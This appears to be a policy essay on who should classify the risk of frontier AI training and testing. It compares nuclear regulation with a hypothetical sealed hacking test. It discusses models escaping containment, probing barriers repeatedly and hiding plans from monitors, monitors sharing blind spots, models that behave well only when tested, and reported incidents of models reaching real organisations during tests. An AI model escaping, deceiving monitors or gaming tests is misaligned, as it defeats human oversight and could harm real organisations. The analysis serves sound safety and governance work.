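### One sealed test, classified twice

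Suppose a developer wants to test how well a new model can break into computers. Staff plan to run 1,000 copies for two days against a simulated company network, on machines without internet access. They would use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, as OpenAI does in its tests.

ONR would classify the test by its unmitigated consequence, which means the developer has to assume that the copies get out and nobody notices or stops them. They could then attack real companies. The July attack on Hugging Face shows that this assumption is realistic. The test belongs in the top class, and under the British arrangements a regulator would normally have to approve it first.

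Some tests would still get a low class under this rule. A model that can only sort photographs of leaves could do little damage even if it escaped. A test would also add little risk if it used a model already on public sale with its refusals in place, because any customer can run that model outside a closed environment.

Now suppose the developer takes its safeguards into account. In this invented example, the closed environment and the separate network barrier around it each fail in 1 run in 100. The monitor catches nine out of ten escapes, and the stop system works nine times out of ten after an alert, so an escape continues 19 percent of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If the failures are independent, the chance that the model gets out and keeps going is about 1 in 53,000 (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.19), which makes the same test look routine.

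ONR lets some operators count a safeguard, but only on conditions that this test would struggle to meet.

| ONR's condition | The sealed test |
|---|---|
| There is sound evidence that the safeguard works | Tests with an earlier, weaker model are poor evidence |
| The work does not affect the safeguard | The model may try to change or get around it |
| The safeguard can withstand the particular fault | The fault is a capable model looking for a way out |
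| It works without further human action | An automatic stop might qualify, but a person who reviews alerts would not |

The developer must also be sure that the safeguard is switched on. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web, these filters did not run on 133 million chats by Anthropic's contractors over eleven months, ending in April 2026. A classification that relied on the filters would have been wrong for those chats, even if the filters worked well elsewhere.

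A complete break between the test machines and the internet comes closest to meeting ONR's conditions, because it does not depend on anyone noticing a problem. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses several barriers to cut the computers off. But in September it also believed the model could not reach the internet. A regulator would need evidence from the equipment as actually set up, and fresh evidence after every change.

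### Layers that the model can act on

A small gap matters more in a safeguard on an AI model than in a nuclear plant's filter. Steam may damage the filter but does not look for its weakest part, whereas a model trained to complete difficult tasks may try one approach after another when something blocks its way.

Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If the model makes 200 different attempts in a run, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2 percent (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰), so about 20 escapes would be expected over 1,000 runs. A test that measured only the first attempt would understate the risk per run by a factor of about 200. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which real ones are not. A capable model could also learn from its failures, which would make escape more likely.

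The larger problem is that the same ability can defeat several layers. A model that is better at finding software flaws may get past both the closed environment and the network barrier, and a deceptive one may also hide its plans from the monitor. This is a common-cause failure, and the shared cause could account for nearly all the risk, as it did with the identical valves in an American reactor. OpenAI also counts the model's own good behaviour as a layer, and if that fails, the model starts trying to get past the others.

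Monitoring often depends on reading the model's written reasoning. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown that this text does not always reflect a model's motives accurately, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions. The company also monitors models with detectors that inspect their internal activity, which gives some protection if the written reasoning is misleading.

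Some of the safeguards are AI models. OpenAI uses them to investigate suspicious activity, and teams of its strongest models try to break out of its closed environments so that staff can fix the gaps. This is a good way to find flaws because it tests the barriers against the abilities they must withstand. However, if the monitor and the model in training come from the same family, they may share a blind spot. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, which would make such shared failures matter more.

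Control Room is more independent, because it runs separately from the job it controls and blocks all output if it fails. A regulator could reasonably give it more credit than a second monitor built from the same model. But Control Room only acts on instructions, so it still depends on the layer that gives them.

### Reasons to defer to developers

Speed is the strongest practical argument for accepting a developer's own classification. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra. If an AI regulator took 45 days to review a model, as the British regulator may for a laboratory's first class 2 project, the developer would often have replaced the model before the review ended. Delays would be a bigger problem in training and testing, where a developer runs many separate jobs, and they could also hold up safety research.

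Developers also know their own models best, as operators do in other industries, but this advantage is smaller when nobody understands the evidence well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it.

Good reviewers are scarce too. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to that of its own employees and compared them to bank examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He thought the six would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. A regulator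 that had to approve every test would need far more people with the same skills and have to compete with developers to hire them.

Developers have also sometimes chosen the more cautious option. OpenAI paused profitable work twice and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic raised its own risk rating. Both pauses followed incidents, so they are better evidence that OpenAI responds to problems than that it classifies work correctly beforehand. The cancellation is more encouraging because OpenAI acted on its own tests before release.

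### Reasons to be wary

A regulator cannot yet check AI developers' risk ratings against a long record of failures, as researchers could with German banks' ratings of their loans. AI developers have had only a few serious incidents, and these involved different models and safeguards.

If a developer completes 300 sealed tests without an escape, it can be 95 percent confident that the true escape rate for tests like these is below about 1 percent (3 / 300). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 tests without an escape. The safety record of a reactor valve can build up over decades, but test results for an AI model apply only to models of similar ability, so much of the record stops being relevant when a more capable model arrives.

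A clean record may also mean that incidents went undetected. Before August, OpenAI did not monitor all runs in which its models used tools, so it could have missed an escape. eWeek reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models reached real organisations during tests, so the problem is not limited to one company.

Competition gives developers a reason to choose low risk classes. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it monitors. On a job that uses $10 million of computing, a class that required no monitoring would save about $2 million, as well as the time staff spend on alerts. Delay can cost a developer more than monitoring does, because a rival may release a better model in the meantime.

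Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic replied that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary. Anthropic could therefore rely on its own assessment to keep working while a competitor stopped. Two months later, METR's reviewers concluded that those safeguards were a weaker reason for confidence than the models' limited abilities. Anthropic may still have been right not to pause, but outsiders had little basis for judging its claim at the time.

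Outsiders still have trouble checking such answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its November assessment of research speed, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate concern for safety as well as commercial reasons. It is also a good argument for having a regulator that can read confidential material when the best evidence is too sensitive to publish.

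### Proposals for the stages before release

Some proposals would start outside scrutiny earlier. METR favours assessing a whole company at regular intervals rather than each model at release. Its pilot in early 2026 assessed four developers this way over one month. Such assessments can cover models that a company never plans to sell, and they do not delay individual jobs. However, a model could finish training and enter staff use between assessments, so the interval would have to shorten as progress sped up.

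OpenAI's September guidelines are more detailed but cover only reinforcement learning. They recommend automatic pauses after serious alerts and tamper-proof records of what agents do. They also suggest setting blocking limits based on how often a model recognises that it is being tested, since a model that behaves well only during tests can be placed in too low a risk class. A regulator could turn several of these recommendations into inspection questions without first deciding how dangerous each model is.

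Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Common standards would make it harder for each developer to write its own scale and then interpret it. The American nuclear industry similarly wrote the guidance for downgrading reactor equipment, but the NRC reviewed it and added warnings. The new AI body would need a similar outside review, because its founders would benefit from lenient risk classes.

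Amodei has called for the government to have the power to block model releases, which would leave training, testing and staff use to the developer. A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress covers both development and release, but Calvin says it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the government to block either. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better.
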